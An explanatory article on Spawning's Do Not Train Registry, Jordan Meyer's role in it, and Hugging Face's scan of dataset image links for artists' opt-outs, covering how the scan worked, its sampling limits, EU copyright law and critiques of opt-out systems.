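# Jordan Meyer and Spawning's partnership with Hugging Face on artists' opt-outs

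## Who is Jordan Meyer, and what did Spawning and Hugging Face each bring?

Jordan Meyer co-founded Spawning, a company that keeps the Do Not Train Registry, a database of opt-outs, or owners' refusals to let AI developers train on their works. Hugging Face runs the Hugging Face Hub, a public website where companies and researchers share AI models and training datasets. In 2023 Hugging Face began checking the image links in some of those datasets against Spawning's registry, so that people looking for a dataset could learn how much of it had been opted out.

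Before Spawning existed, Meyer had worked with its two best-known founders, the musician Holly Herndon and the artist Mathew Dryhurst. In a text for the Whitney Museum, they name Meyer as their collaborator on *CLASSIFIED* (2021), a portrait project about what AI models had learned about Herndon. She was famous enough that a text-to-image model, given her name, would produce someone who looked like her. The three devised a way to extract her embedding, the numerical representation of a person or concept inside such a model. Herndon and Dryhurst say the technique later became known as textual inversion.

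Spawning launched on 14 September 2022. Input's *This couple is launching an organization to protect artists* described it that day as a partnership between the artists Herndon and Dryhurst and the two founders of the WolfBear software studio, Meyer and Patrick Hoepner. Herndon and Dryhurst had trained neural networks since about 2016, and had decided to use only their own data or data from people who agreed. They wanted a standard, then called Source+, that would let visual artists, musicians and writers opt in to or out of AI training. Dryhurst said Spawning could pass an artist's wishes to every AI service at once and spare the artist "chasing individual organizations down". He did not want to build tools for copyright takedowns, and he expected that more artists would eventually opt in than out.

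The phrase "consent layer for AI" comes from a later Spawning post, *Announcing Source.Plus*, where it heads a short account of the company's purpose. In software, a layer is a shared service that other programs rely on. Spawning says in the post that it had set out to solve two problems: rights holders had little control over the use of their work in AI, and few ways to earn money from it. The registry addresses the first problem. For the second, Spawning was then still planning collections that artists could license to developers at prices the artists set.

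Herndon and Dryhurst spoke for Spawning at the launch, while Meyer is credited on much of the technical work. In WAMC's *New tools help artists fight AI by directly disrupting the systems* (2023), an NPR story, Meyer speaks for the company about Kudurru, a Spawning tool that detects programs collecting images in bulk and either blocks them or sends them junk. Meyer is also the first author of *Public Domain 12M* (Meyer, Padgett and colleagues, 2024), which presents a training dataset of 12.4 million public domain images. By 2026, the University of Oxford's biography *Mat Dryhurst* described the larger project in the past tense: Spawning "attempted to build" a permissions protocol for the whole web. The biography also describes Spawning's tools as influential in policy discussion.

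### Datasets made of links

The registry's design follows from the fact that most large image-text datasets contain no images. Models such as Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image generator, learn to connect words with pictures from these datasets. The best-known example is LAION-5B, which the German non-profit LAION released in 2022. It is in effect a table with about 5.8 billion rows. Spawning's *Opt-outs that Work in the World of AI Data Scraping* explains that each row holds an image's web address, a caption, and some scores that help with filtering, such as the probability that the image has a watermark.

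Building such a table is a large job. The compilers extract image links from the archives of Common Crawl, an organisation that copies the text and code of web pages on a huge scale, and then clean up duplicates and poor entries. Few model developers want to repeat that work, so they start from a finished table and use a program to fetch each image from the server that holds it. Each developer who uses the dataset has to download the images separately, which Spawning's *Reflections on the Hamburg Court's Ruling on LAION* says happens "sometimes months or years later" than the original collection.

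This arrangement causes problems for artists. Nobody can see which pictures are in the dataset without following the links, and the table doesn't record the web page where each link first appeared, so the owner's name and the licence are lost. The picture at an address can also change. Spawning gives the example of a link that once led to a picture of a cactus and later led to one of a platypus. Some links stop working altogether. Meyer and colleagues cite a Pew Research finding that about 38 per cent of the web pages that existed in 2013 were gone a decade later.

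But the delay also gives artists time to object. If each new model requires a new download, an owner who objects after the dataset's release can still keep a work out of the next model, provided the developer checks for objections before downloading the files. Such an opt-out does not affect models that already exist.

Websites have long used a small text file called robots.txt to turn away automated visitors, but Spawning considers it inadequate for opting images out of AI training. The file is meant for crawlers, the programs that read web pages. The program that downloads training images goes straight to each image and normally never checks robots.txt. Spawning argues that going back to read the file for each of a billion links would take too much time and computing. Many artists also cannot edit the file, because their pictures are on sites that belong to someone else. Spawning therefore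 records opt-outs by the address of each media file, which the downloading program already has. Developers can send a list of addresses to the Spawning API, a service that other software can query, to find out which are opted out.

### What the Hub added

Hugging Face could make developers aware of the registry, which is useless to those who have never heard of it. Developers who start from a finished table often get it from a page on the Hub, and a notice there reaches them before they download any images. They reach the artists' own websites too late in the process, and there are far too many of those sites for anyone to read. However, someone who already has a copy of the table, or finds one elsewhere, can use it without opening the Hub page.

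The Hub's pages could already include this kind of information, since anyone who uploads a dataset can add documentation. When Meyer and colleagues released their public domain images there, they included a datasheet, a structured description of what a dataset contains and how it was assembled. Spawning used the Hub as well as supplying it, and its page there lists Meyer as a member and offers five datasets and no public models.

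Hugging Face is mainly a host here, and it has chosen to limit its power over the people who train models. Yacine Jernite, who leads its machine learning and society team, told the reporter for the WAMC story that several artists had objected to models on the Hub trained on their work, and that some had asked for the models to be removed. The developers did not have to comply, but in Jernite's experience they tended to, though he gave no numbers. He wanted data to be broadly available for research and development, and AI companies to respect opt-outs. He welcomed "any tool that is going to allow artists to express their consent".

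Not everyone at the company acted in line with that view. The blog post *Bluesky, AI, and the battle for consent on the open web* recounts how Daniel van Strien, a machine learning librarian at Hugging Face, turned a million posts from the social network Bluesky into a dataset for AI work without asking the people who wrote them. After an outcry, he took it down and apologised. A registry of image addresses would not have prevented this, because the posts were text, but the episode shows how readily people in the field treat public data as free to collect.

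### How a work enters the registry

An artist has several ways in, and Spawning's *One Size Does Not Fit All* is frank about the gaps in each.

Spawning recommends that people with their own website first register the whole domain. The owner enters the domain into Have I Been Trained?, Spawning's search site, and proves ownership by writing from an official email address at that domain. The registration covers every media file on the site, including any the owner adds later. It does not cover files that appear on the site but are stored on another server, such as an embedded YouTube video or images stored by a separate delivery service.

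Have I Been Trained? lets anyone search the images in LAION-5B, select their own and add them to the registry. It requires no technical skill and works for pictures on sites the user doesn't control. However, the search finds only images, and only those already in LAION-5B, so a painting posted last week will not turn up.

The browser extension covers the remaining cases by letting a user opt out a file on any web page, such as a copy of an illustration that a stranger has posted on Instagram. The user has to know where the copy is, which is difficult for anyone whose work has spread widely. Few people seem to have used the extension in Firefox. Spawning's listing in Mozilla's add-on store shows 90 users and a last update in November 2023.

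Site owners who would rather not register can publish their wishes in a file called ai.txt. Spawning's *ai.txt* proposes the file as a counterpart to robots.txt. Downloading programs would read it when they fetch media, and the Spawning API would pass the permissions on to partners, including Hugging Face and Stability AI. IPTC's */ai.txt*, a count by the news industry's technical standards body, found the file on only 4 of 502 news publishers' sites.

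All of these routes require people or sites to opt out one at a time. Deals with platforms could deliver opt-outs in bulk, because ArtStation, a portfolio site for artists, and Shutterstock, a stock image agency, hold very large numbers of pictures. According to The Decoder's *Artists remove 80 million images from Stable Diffusion 3 training data*, these platforms either let their artists opt out or excluded images by default. An opt-out that arrived this way may therefore record a platform's policy rather than an artist's decision. GamesIndustry.biz's *Sweeney* reports that ArtStation, which Epic Games owns, also had its own "noAI" tag, which forbids AI systems to use a work.

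By 2026, the *Spawning Do Not Train Registry* entry in the datalicenses.pages.dev catalogue listed the public site as under maintenance. The search and the domain form are both on that site, so new opt-outs by either route would have to wait.

### How large the registry is, and what it counts

Spawning announced its first big total of opt-outs in March 2023, just after the deadline for opting out of the next version of Stable Diffusion. Stability AI had promised to honour the requests. According to Open Future's *Spawning.ai announces to have collected opt-out requests for 80 million artworks* (2023), just over 40,000 artworks came through Have I Been Trained?, and the remaining 79 million or more came through platforms and large rights holders. HOLO's *78 Million Artworks Removed from AI Training, Artist-Activist Group Says* quotes a version of the announcement that gives the total as 78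 million.

So artists and other individuals using the website supplied about one opt-out in every two thousand. This may be partly because of the tool's limits at the time. The Decoder reports that Spawning reviewed each claim by hand, and that a way to remove many of an artist's images at once was not ready in time. With so few opt-outs coming from individuals, the headline figure is good evidence that a few large platforms took part. It is a poor measure of how many artists object to AI training, because neither Open Future nor The Decoder separates the images whose makers chose to opt out from those that a platform excluded by default.

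80 million was also a small share of the datasets. The Decoder puts it at about three per cent of the more than two billion LAION images that Stable Diffusion used, and it is less than one and a half per cent of all of LAION-5B.

Later figures are much higher. *Bluesky, AI, and the battle for consent on the open web* credits the registry with more than 1.5 billion entries, but the source of that number is unclear. The company's own figure is higher still. In an October 2024 paper, Meyer and colleagues wrote of about 2 billion URLs "covered by" the registry. This figure counts web addresses, so a painting that appears at five addresses can account for five of the 2 billion, and one photographer who registers a domain can account for thousands.

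Copies raise the count further. Spawning says it automatically opts out exact duplicates of a work that appear elsewhere, which seems to conflict slightly with another of its posts saying owners must register each location separately. Perhaps the automatic step works only for copies Spawning has already indexed. The rise from 80 million to 2 billion in nineteen months cannot be used as a growth rate, because the first figure was for artworks in LAION-5B and the second is for addresses across the web. The second figure also comes with no breakdown by route and no count of the people behind the addresses.

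The opt-outs are also unevenly spread. For their public domain dataset, Meyer and colleagues gathered about 38 million image URLs from museums, libraries, Wikimedia Commons and the nature-observation site iNaturalist, checked them against the registry, and found that none had been opted out. A dataset may therefore contain many opted-out URLs or none, depending on where its compilers found their images, and a developer can't tell which from the registry's total.

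## How did the opt-outs reach datasets on Hugging Face?

In April 2023, Hugging Face wrote software that checks a dataset's links against the registry to find how many have been opted out. It built this scan into the dataset viewer, the part of the Hub that displays a dataset's rows in the browser. The scan first appears in Hugging Face's public development record as a proposal titled "Opt-in / opt-out URLs scan with Spawning". Quentin Lhoest of Hugging Face opened the proposal on 11 April, and it closed on 21 April. The company evidently finished the work rather than abandoning it, since a later copy of the viewer's code contains the scan.

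Lhoest described software that would find web addresses in a dataset and check with Spawning how many of them artists had opted out of training or opted in, meaning they had given permission. It would scan only the first 100,000 rows, which took a few seconds. Scans of full datasets could come later. The software streamed the rows, reading them over the network without first saving the whole table, so that it could handle very large datasets such as LAION-2B, the part of LAION-5B with English captions.

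### From rows to a count

The later, undated copy of Hugging Face's code divides the work into three jobs. The first looks for columns that hold image links. If it finds none, the scan ends and records zeros.

The second job reads up to 100,000 rows, collects the links from those columns and sends them to the Spawning API. It saves the address of every opted-out link, with its row number and column name. The third job omits that list and reports how many links the software checked, how many were opt-ins and how many were opt-outs, and whether the software reached the end of the data.

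Hugging Face's programmers tested the scan on a toy dataset of four rows, in which the first link was an opt-out and the last an opt-in. With a limit of four rows or more, they expected the scan to count one of each. With a limit of three, the scan missed the opt-in and the result was flagged as incomplete. In a real dataset, the scan likewise misses every link after the 100,000th row. The programmers also gave the software a wrong address for Spawning's service to check that it produced an error. Without that error, an outage at Spawning could make a dataset look free of opt-outs.

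### The exchange with the Spawning API

Spawning wrote a Python package called Data Diligence for model developers. According to the package's source code, the developer's program sends links to the Spawning API as plain text, one per line, with an access key. The API returns each link with an "optOut" value of true or false.

The developer can use those values in two ways. One function in the package returns the list with the opted-out links removed. The other returns a yes or no for every link, so a developer can label the rows and decide later what to do with them. If Spawning's service still fails after several attempts, the package stops with an error rather than treating the unchecked links as allowed.

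Hugging Face's scan used the same version of the API, but its limits were different:

| | Hub scan | Data Diligence |
|---|---|---|
| Links per request | 1,000 | up to 10,000 |
| Requests in progress at once | up to 100 | up to 10 |
| Requests per second | up to 50 | no set limit |
| Links checked | those in the first 100,000 rows | all those the developer submits |
| Result | totals | a filtered list, or a yes or no per link |

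These settings fit Lhoest's estimate of a few seconds. For a dataset with one link per row, 100,000 rows need 100 requests, which take at least two seconds at 50 a second. At the same rate, the 5.8 billion rows of LAION-5B would need 5.8 million requests and about 32 hours, plus any time for reading the table. The viewer's default settings stop any job after 20 minutes, which is long enough to check at most 60 million links. Hugging Face would therefore have had to split a full scan into many jobs, but the number of requests alone did not make a full scan impractical.

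The full scans don't seem to have followed. In May 2026, Hugging Face's *Dataset viewer server API*, which describes the technical service behind the viewer, still gave the limit as "the first 100K rows at the moment".

### What visitors to the Hub saw

In a 2023 post on ways for creators to signal their wishes about AI, the open-licence non-profit Creative Commons reported that eligible datasets on Hugging Face "now show a data report powered by Spawning's API". Model developers could see in the data report what had been opted out and how to remove it.

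The exact launch date is unclear. The opt-out report was on the site before 13 September 2023, since the post invites readers to an event on that date, and it probably went up after Lhoest's proposal closed on 21 April. Creative Commons doesn't define "eligible", but going by the code, a dataset needed at least one column of image links that the viewer could read.

The public service gives only totals, although "what data has been opted out" could mean a list of individual works. Hugging Face's description of the service includes the number of links checked, opted in and opted out, but no addresses or row numbers. Hugging Face did have those details, because the second job saved them. In that limited sense, the software marked individual rows, but on the company's own servers, where visitors couldn't see them.

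The scan read the dataset and stored its results separately without deleting any rows, so anyone who downloaded the table afterwards still got every opted-out link. Removing the links from a dataset on the Hub would have meant altering files that someone else had uploaded. Even with the opt-out report, model developers had to remove the links themselves. They could not simply filter the table with Hugging Face's findings and had to send the links to Spawning again, this time all of them. Data Diligence was the obvious tool for this, though Creative Commons does not name it. Checking LAION-5B with it would take 580,000 requests of 10,000 links each.

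It is harder to tell how long the scan stayed in use. *Consent by Design* (2025), an article in the community section of Hugging Face's site, describes the Spawning API as "currently implemented on Hugging Face's ecosystem". But it also gives the registry's size as about 80 million, a figure then two years old, so its description of the API may also have been out of date. The technical description is better evidence, because it still listed the scan in May 2026 and gave addresses for trying it. Even so, the scan depends on another company's service and could have stopped working without being removed from the documentation. According to the technical description, Hugging Face had also not yet written the feature's user guide.

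### How much the first 100,000 rows reveal

The same description includes results for a real dataset, Google's Conceptual Captions, which pairs image links with captions. Of the 215,840 links checked, 54,760 (about 25 per cent) were opt-outs and none were opt-ins. The total is above the software's limit of 100,000 because the limit applies separately to each split, a named part of a dataset such as the training or validation portion.

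The opt-out rate varied widely within the dataset. In the subset called "labeled", 16,579 of 100,000 links were opt-outs, or about 17 per cent. The other 115,840 links included 38,181 opt-outs, or 33 per cent. A developer who looked only at the labelled subset would have underestimated the rate in the rest by half.

Some arithmetic for LAION-5B helps to separate the different weaknesses of such a sample. The following example is illustrative and doesn't come from an actual scan. Suppose that the 80 million opt-outs Spawning announced in March 2023 are spread evenly through the dataset's 5.8 billion rows, and that the scan treats the dataset as a single table:

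- The share of opted-out rows is 80 million divided by 5.8 billion, or about 1.4 per cent.
- The first 100,000 rows should then contain about 1,400 opt-outs.
- Those 100,000 rows are less than 0.002 per cent of the dataset.

Under these assumptions, the estimate would be a good one despite the last figure. As with an opinion poll, a tiny sample can still give the right proportion. If the rows are thoroughly mixed, the count would fall between roughly 1,300 and 1,450 in 95 out of 100 such samples. A developer could conclude with some confidence that between 1.3 and 1.5 per cent of the whole dataset was opted out.

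The scan reads only a sample of the rows, so it would find 1,400 of the 80 million opted-out links. A developer who deleted those 1,400 links would still download almost all of the opted-out pictures.

The assumption that opted-out images are evenly mixed through the dataset is also doubtful. The scan takes the first rows because they are the easiest to stream, but rows are usually not in random order. If the compilers listed links in the order they found them, images from the same site may be grouped together. Opt-outs also cluster by site, since most of those Open Future counted came in bulk from platforms. If the first 100,000 rows came mainly from one portfolio site, or from museum collections, the result could be far from the rate for the whole dataset.

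A random sample of the same size would avoid this, but it is awkward to draw from a stream. Lhoest suggested that the scan could later use the viewer's Parquet exports, copies of datasets in a format that lets software jump to chosen parts of a table. That might have made random sampling easier, but it would not have fully solved the problem for the largest datasets, because Hugging Face says the service may process only part of a dataset, typically the first 5 gigabytes.

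The counts also go out of date. Hugging Face's code stores the results, and the scan's settings include no schedule for repeating it. An artist who registered after one scan would be missing from that dataset's total until the next scan. The registry grew a great deal after the spring of 2023, so a count from that spring could be much too low.

### The limits of matching by web address

Even a complete and recent scan would miss some opted-out works, because the software compares web addresses rather than the images themselves. If an illustrator registers the image file on her own website, but the dataset links to a copy on a fan's blog, the scan counts the picture as available. Spawning's automatic check for exact duplicates may catch some copies, but not cropped or resized ones, because those are different files.

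The picture at an address can also change. If the illustrator redesigns her site and her picture moves, the opt-out still applies to the old file address. A different picture that later appears there will be opted out, though its owner may never have wanted that.

The scan can't check datasets that contain image files instead of links. The technical description gives the example of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, for which every count is zero. That is harmless for MNIST, but the scan would return the same zeros if someone downloaded a million pictures from the addresses in LAION-5B and uploaded the files to the Hub as a new dataset with no link column. The result includes a separate value for whether the dataset has any columns of image links. Developers need to check it to tell whether a zero means that the software found no opt-outs or that it had nothing to check.

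Data Diligence partly avoids this problem by reading signals besides the registry. The package's documentation, Spawning's *datadiligence*, lists two. One is a header, a short instruction that the art site DeviantArt's servers send along with a file. The other is C2PA metadata, information about a file's origin that can be stored inside the file itself. A program has to contact the server to see the header, but the package can check the metadata on the developer's own computer without knowing where the picture came from. Metadata stored in the file can also stay with copies as they move around the web, unless someone removes it.

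The Hub scan checked only the Spawning API. It would not count an artist who relied on one of the other signals, unless Spawning had also entered the work in the registry. Data Diligence was meant to add new opt-out methods as they appeared, but the *Spawning Data Diligence* entry in the datalicenses.pages.dev catalogue dates the tool's latest release, version 0.1.7, to October 2024, so it may not recognise methods that came into use later.

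Neither tool affects pictures a developer already holds unless the developer chooses to use it. Someone who saved the LAION images in 2022 can keep training models on them without contacting the original servers, the Hub or Spawning. If the developer kept the web addresses with the files, Data Diligence could still identify the images that artists have since opted out, and the developer could delete them. Without the addresses, the developer could identify those images only by a signal inside the files.

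## What did Meyer say for this approach, and how have critics answered?

Meyer seems to have made no public statement about the partnership with Hugging Face. The closest is a passage in the October 2024 paper on public domain images, where Meyer and colleagues contrast their own dataset, which had no opt-outs, with Google's Conceptual Captions. They cite the Hub scan for an opt-out rate of about 25 per cent. They apply that rate to the whole of Conceptual Captions, about 3.3 million items, although the scan covered only a small part of it. An unsigned Spawning post, *Responsible Dataset Creation and Governance*, more accurately uses the word "sampling". Meyer used the partnership's scan as evidence against scraped datasets, but didn't explain why Spawning wanted the partnership.

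Meyer discussed the wider problem most fully in an interview about a new image library, in TechCrunch's *Spawning wants to build more ethical AI training datasets* (2024). Meyer said that artists had had "little control over how their data is used for AI training", that developers had lacked good alternatives that made it easy to respect data rights, and that training "frequently defaults to using the easiest available data". The opt-out report on the Hub is consistent with that account of the problem, because it put information about refusals where developers were already choosing data. But Meyer did not make this connection in the interview, and the reporter, not Meyer, named Hugging Face as a partner. Speaking to WAMC about Kudurru, Meyer wanted artists to be able to "communicate differently to the bots and the scrapers" than to their fans.

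Others at Spawning said more than Meyer. In December 2022 Dryhurst told MIT Technology Review that the opt-out service might supplement legislation, or make up for its absence, until there were clear rules or industry standards. In early 2024 another unsigned Spawning post, *In the EU, Opt-outs Are the Way Forward*, called Stability AI and Hugging Face "ahead of the curve" for respecting opt-outs and predicted that other large developers would follow. As chief executive, Meyer presumably agreed with the post, but there is no evidence that Meyer wrote it.

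### The case for checking at download

Spawning also made its technical argument in unsigned posts. It starts from the weaknesses of robots.txt, which many artists cannot edit and which downloading programs do not normally read. Even artists with their own sites have a problem, because people compiling a dataset who find a picture on a fan's blog have no reason to read robots.txt on the artist's site.

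Spawning also holds that owners can withdraw consent at any time, for example because they have signed a licensing deal. Suppose a photographer allows crawlers on their site in 2021, a dataset with links to the photographs comes out in 2022, and the photographer blocks crawlers in 2023. A developer who downloads the images through the dataset's links in 2024 normally won't see the block, but would find a 2023 opt-out by checking the registry.

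Spawning wants developers to check each file's address through one shared service just before they download it. It argues that owners cannot file a refusal with every developer, and that developers cannot support every method of refusing. It warns that without a shared service, the largest developers will each choose a system that suits them, as it says Google and Meta have begun to do, and small organisations and individual researchers will be left out.

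Independent research supports the complaint that opt-out methods are scattered. In *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, Lee and Hong (2025) studied DataComp, a dataset of 12.8 billion image-text pairs. They found that owners express their wishes through copyright notices, watermarks, metadata, terms of service and robots.txt, and that the people who collect training data do not fully respect these. Lee and Hong call for a unified framework. Their findings also point to a gap in the registry, since an owner who has relied on a watermark or a copyright notice will not be in it.

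The two systems compare as follows:

| | robots.txt | Do Not Train Registry |
|---|---|---|
| Who can refuse | whoever runs the website | a domain's owner, or a user who selects individual files |
| What a refusal covers | all or part of one site | a domain's media files, or a single file |
| When software normally reads it | when a crawler collects pages | when a developer downloads files |
| Choice between developers | yes, by naming each crawler | no |
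| Who keeps the record | each website | Spawning |

Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken*, write that a registry gets consent from creators rather than from web hosts, as robots.txt does, but takes more work to compile because it is so detailed. They add that many developers may ignore both. There is some evidence of this for robots.txt. Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026), in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*, cite research which found that many bots rarely check the file, that compliance falls as the rules get stricter, and that some bots pose as others with fewer restrictions. Spawning has no stronger way to enforce its opt-outs than robots.txt does.

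Spawning often calls its method a "time-of-training" check, but its Data Diligence tool checks for opt-outs while the files are downloading. A developer who trains five models over three years on one saved copy would have to repeat the check before training each one to catch new opt-outs.

### What EU law requires

In the European Union, copyright owners have a legal right to opt out of some AI training. *Defining best practices for opting out of ML training* (Keller and Warso, 2023), a brief for the think tank Open Future, explains the two relevant parts of the EU's 2019 copyright directive. Both concern text and data mining, the automated analysis of digital material to find things such as patterns and correlations.

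- Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions copy works for scientific research, provided they have lawful access. Owners cannot opt out.
- Article 4 lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, including for profit, unless the owner has "expressly reserved" that use "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means".

The directive came before the boom in generative AI, and lawyers disagreed about whether Article 4 covered AI training at all. The EU's AI Act largely settled that question. Providers of general-purpose AI models must now have a policy for recognising opt-outs, as Rendle, Archer and colleagues (2025) told a copyright conference in *A Thousand Times No*. The form an opt-out has to take remains unsettled.

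In early 2024, Spawning wrote that its registry "meets the opt-out requirements of all EU member states", and that the Spawning API and Data Diligence put developers in compliance across the EU. A few paragraphs earlier, it had acknowledged that the requirements differ between countries. Spawning was promising that artists could rely on a registry entry as a valid opt-out, and that developers who used its tools would catch every valid opt-out.

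### The Hamburg rulings

The best test so far is a German case about the dataset that Spawning's search site was built around. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION for copying one of his pictures from a stock photo site. LAION had downloaded it to check with an AI model whether the caption matched the image.

The Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION in 2024 under Germany's version of Article 3. According to TechnoLlama's *LAION wins copyright infringement lawsuit in German court*, LAION gave the dataset away and there was no evidence that a commercial body controlled its work. An opt-out could not have prevented this kind of copying. COMMUNIA, a group that campaigns for the public domain, concluded that Kneschke should have sued a for-profit company that trained on the dataset instead of LAION.

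The judges also commented on Article 4, though they did not need it to decide the case. The stock site's terms banned automated programs in ordinary language, without mentioning data mining. The judges thought this could count as machine-readable because AI models can now interpret such text. Data Diligence looks for structured signals and does not interpret a website's terms, so a developer relying on it could miss opt-outs that a court would uphold. The judges also accepted that the site could opt the picture out even though it held only a non-exclusive licence. That helps Spawning, since most of its early opt-outs came from platforms and large rights holders.

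Kneschke lost his appeal on 10 December 2025. Westphal and Preiss (2025), in *German photographer loses appeal; court rules Laion's scraping met copyright rules*, report that the judges found the opt-out invalid because it was not machine-readable. According to Paul Keller in Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025), the judges required that software be able to interpret an opt-out well enough to exclude the work automatically. They applied this test to the technology of late 2021, when LAION made the copy. Keller doubts they would reach the same result for a copy made in 2025.

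The registry looks well suited to that test, because the Spawning API returns true or false for each address. But the Hamburg judges were not considering a registry, and developers have to know about this one to check it. In 2024 an Amsterdam court required that automated systems be able to detect an opt-out in practice. A robots.txt file is always in the same place on a website, but there doesn't have to be anything at an image's address that points to Spawning's database.

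A Danish court reached the opposite conclusion in October 2025 and accepted a ban written into an ordinary web page. Neither the Dutch nor the Danish case concerned AI training. But if the Danish approach holds, Spawning promised developers too much, because its tools would miss opt-outs that are valid in Denmark. These cases have not yet tested its promise to artists.

The appeal ruling also weakens Spawning's reading of the 2024 judgment, which had treated creating a dataset, training a model and using that model as separate steps. Spawning argued that this implicitly moved enforcement to the training stage, though it conceded that the court had not recommended checks at that stage. But the appeal court applied Article 4 to copies LAION made while building the dataset. Commercial compilers therefore have reason to check for opt-outs when they build a dataset too, and a later check by the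 developer cannot replace theirs.

EU officials have so far been clearest about robots.txt, the method Spawning considers inadequate. Rendle and colleagues note that companies that signed the EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI promised to use crawlers that follow it. The code is vague about other methods. In December 2025 the European Commission was consulting on a list of protocols that these companies would have to honour. A place on that list would help registered artists much more than Spawning's own assurance.

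### Does silence mean consent?

Critics of opt-outs object mainly that developers can use a work until its owner refuses, whereas an opt-in system would require them to get permission first. Ed Newton-Rex, a composer, argues in *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs* (2024) that most people who would refuse never get the chance. When the music library AudioSparx let its members opt out of a training deal with Stability AI, only 10 per cent did. Yet in a poll of 4,274 songwriters, composers and publishers in Australia and New Zealand, 95 per cent said that AI developers should have to ask permission.

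These figures are less damning than they look, because they come from different groups and some AudioSparx members may have been happy with a negotiated deal. Newton-Rex has better evidence from Udemy, an online teaching company, where many teachers heard about the opt-out period only after it had closed. Cloudflare, an internet services company, also found that 16 per cent of the 100 most visited sites on its network blocked AI crawlers, but only 3 per cent of the top million did. Similarly, very few of Spawning's early opt-outs came from individuals.

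Research by the Data Provenance Initiative found that websites had restricted about 25 per cent of the data from the best sources in some training datasets, but only 5 per cent of all the data. Newton-Rex sees the gap as evidence that smaller owners get left behind. Spawning worries more about the 25 per cent, which it sees as a sign that blanket blocks on crawlers are closing off the web and hurting smaller developers.

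Newton-Rex says that owners must opt out every future work separately. Spawning's domain registration partly answers this complaint because it covers files added later, but it doesn't cover copies on other people's sites. Rasin, a law student at Berkeley, compares the owner to a songwriter who has to hunt down every song that borrows from theirs, when normally the borrower would have to get a licence. Meyer seems to have responded by offering opt-in as well, telling TechCrunch that the new image library would be a "universal 'opt-in' platform". That gives willing artists another choice but doesn't change the default for everyone else's work.

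Keller and Warso defend allowing use by default. They argue that nobody actively manages most copyrighted material, and that an opt-out system keeps it available while letting owners who care refuse. They differ from Newton-Rex mainly over material like an abandoned blog full of photographs. Keller and Warso would leave it open to use, while Newton-Rex would require a developer to find the owner and ask. Keller and Warso's position would be easier to accept if owners who object could reliably find and use an opt-out, but the figures from Udemy and Spawning suggest that many can't. In a draft report of May 2025, the US Copyright Office sided with copyright owners, finding opt-outs inconsistent with the basic principle that using someone's work requires consent.

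### Is yes or no enough?

The Spawning API gives the same answer for every purpose, so an illustrator cannot use it to allow a university's model but refuse a company's. Longpre and colleagues make the same criticism of robots.txt-style signals, which cannot express a condition such as "only non-commercial open-source models".

Hutiri and colleagues at Sony AI go further. A single music track may have several singers, a songwriter, a producer and a sampled artist, all with different wishes. They propose that software check permission each time someone asks a model to generate something, so that owners can allow some uses and forbid others. This would give owners far more control than a registry, but anyone who downloads an open model from a site like the Hub could run it without the check.

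Meyer's co-founders had a practical reason to keep the question simple. In Adobe Design's *Rethinking creativity in the digital era*, they describe an experiment with recordings in which people did not want to think about "microdetails" but "like being asked". Contributors to an art project may be less particular than professionals whose income is at stake. Spawning did plan to let owners set different levels of consent through ai.txt, but developers and owners would have to agree on what each level means, which has proved difficult. Keller, who helps edit a draft vocabulary for the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, reports that by December 2025 the draft defined only two terms and that neither was close to agreement.

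### Who checks ownership, and who runs the registry?

Someone could register a rival's pictures, or works that are free for anyone to use. Spawning gave Keller and Warso's readers little detail about how it would stop this, except that it verified the identity of people who opted out more than a certain number of works. It could review claims manually for 40,000 artworks, but hardly for 2 billion addresses. Meyer's statement "We employ moderators to verify data ownership" was about the image library, not the registry.

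One piece of evidence suggests that people have not been registering public domain works on a large scale. If they had, Meyer and colleagues should have found some when they checked the links for their own dataset. The check would have missed copies at other addresses, and it provides no evidence about false claims between living artists.

Balan, Black and colleagues (2023), in *DECORAIT*, propose a different design, in which a blockchain (a distributed ledger) records ownership and consent, and software traces images by their appearance. This would reduce dependence on one company, but it would not by itself show that the first person to claim a picture was telling the truth.

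Relying on Spawning is a concern because it is a for-profit company that had raised $3 million from investors. TechCrunch's reporter called it "a big if" whether such a company would always act in artists' interests. Keller and Warso wanted the European Commission to list acceptable opt-out methods and treat their providers equally, with room for services like the Spawning API that combine several methods. In the longer run, they wanted a standard that no interested party controlled.

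Spawning replies that it never meant to own the standard. It describes ai.txt as a community-governed project that others should help to refine, and it took part in Open Future's work on a shared vocabulary. Data Diligence is open source and reads other organisations' signals. A competitor could copy the software, but unless Spawning shared the registry's records, the competitor would have to ask the artists and platforms to opt out again.

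## Did model developers act on the opt-outs?

Hugging Face and Stability AI appear to be the only model developers publicly identified as having removed registered works before training. Hugging Face reported doing so for a model it released in 2023. The main evidence that Stability AI did so is a statement by Spawning. Removal goes further than displaying opt-outs, as the Hub does, or promising to honour them, because neither keeps a picture out of a model.

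### Stability AI's promise

In December 2022, Spawning announced that Stability AI would honour artists' opt-outs when it trained Stable Diffusion 3. In VentureBeat's *Stability AI to honor artist opt out requests for Stable Diffusion 3*, Dryhurst said that Spawning had been talking to Stability AI and LAION for months and that both had been "immediately responsive". Artists had until 3 March 2023 to register.

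In May 2023, Stability AI itself told the US Congress, in a statement titled *Implications of AI for the Creative Process*, that it had asked creators for opt-outs and would honour them in "upcoming" releases of Stable Diffusion. It also maintained that training on copyrighted work was fair use, which US law permits without the owner's consent. On that view, honouring the opt-outs was voluntary and the company could have stopped at any time.

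The statement to Congress was broader than the December announcement, which had named only version 3. Stability AI released another image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, in the summer of 2023. Nothing in Spawning's later statement suggests that Stability AI had removed opted-out works from that model's training data.

Spawning made that later statement in February 2024, just after Stability AI announced Stable Diffusion 3. It wrote that this model and Stable Cascade, another Stability AI image generator, had "both removed images that were opted out", and called this "a huge win for rights holders". Spawning did not say how many images Stability AI had removed or how recent a copy of the registry the company had used. Artists who registered after the March 2023 deadline therefore cannot tell from the post whether Stability AI excluded their work.

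### Checking the claim

A few weeks later, Stability AI's researchers described the new model in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024). They list what they filtered out before large-scale training: sexually explicit images, images with low aesthetic scores, and duplicates. Opted-out images are not on the list, although it was an obvious place to confirm their removal. This doesn't contradict Spawning, since Stability AI could have removed them earlier, when it downloaded the data.

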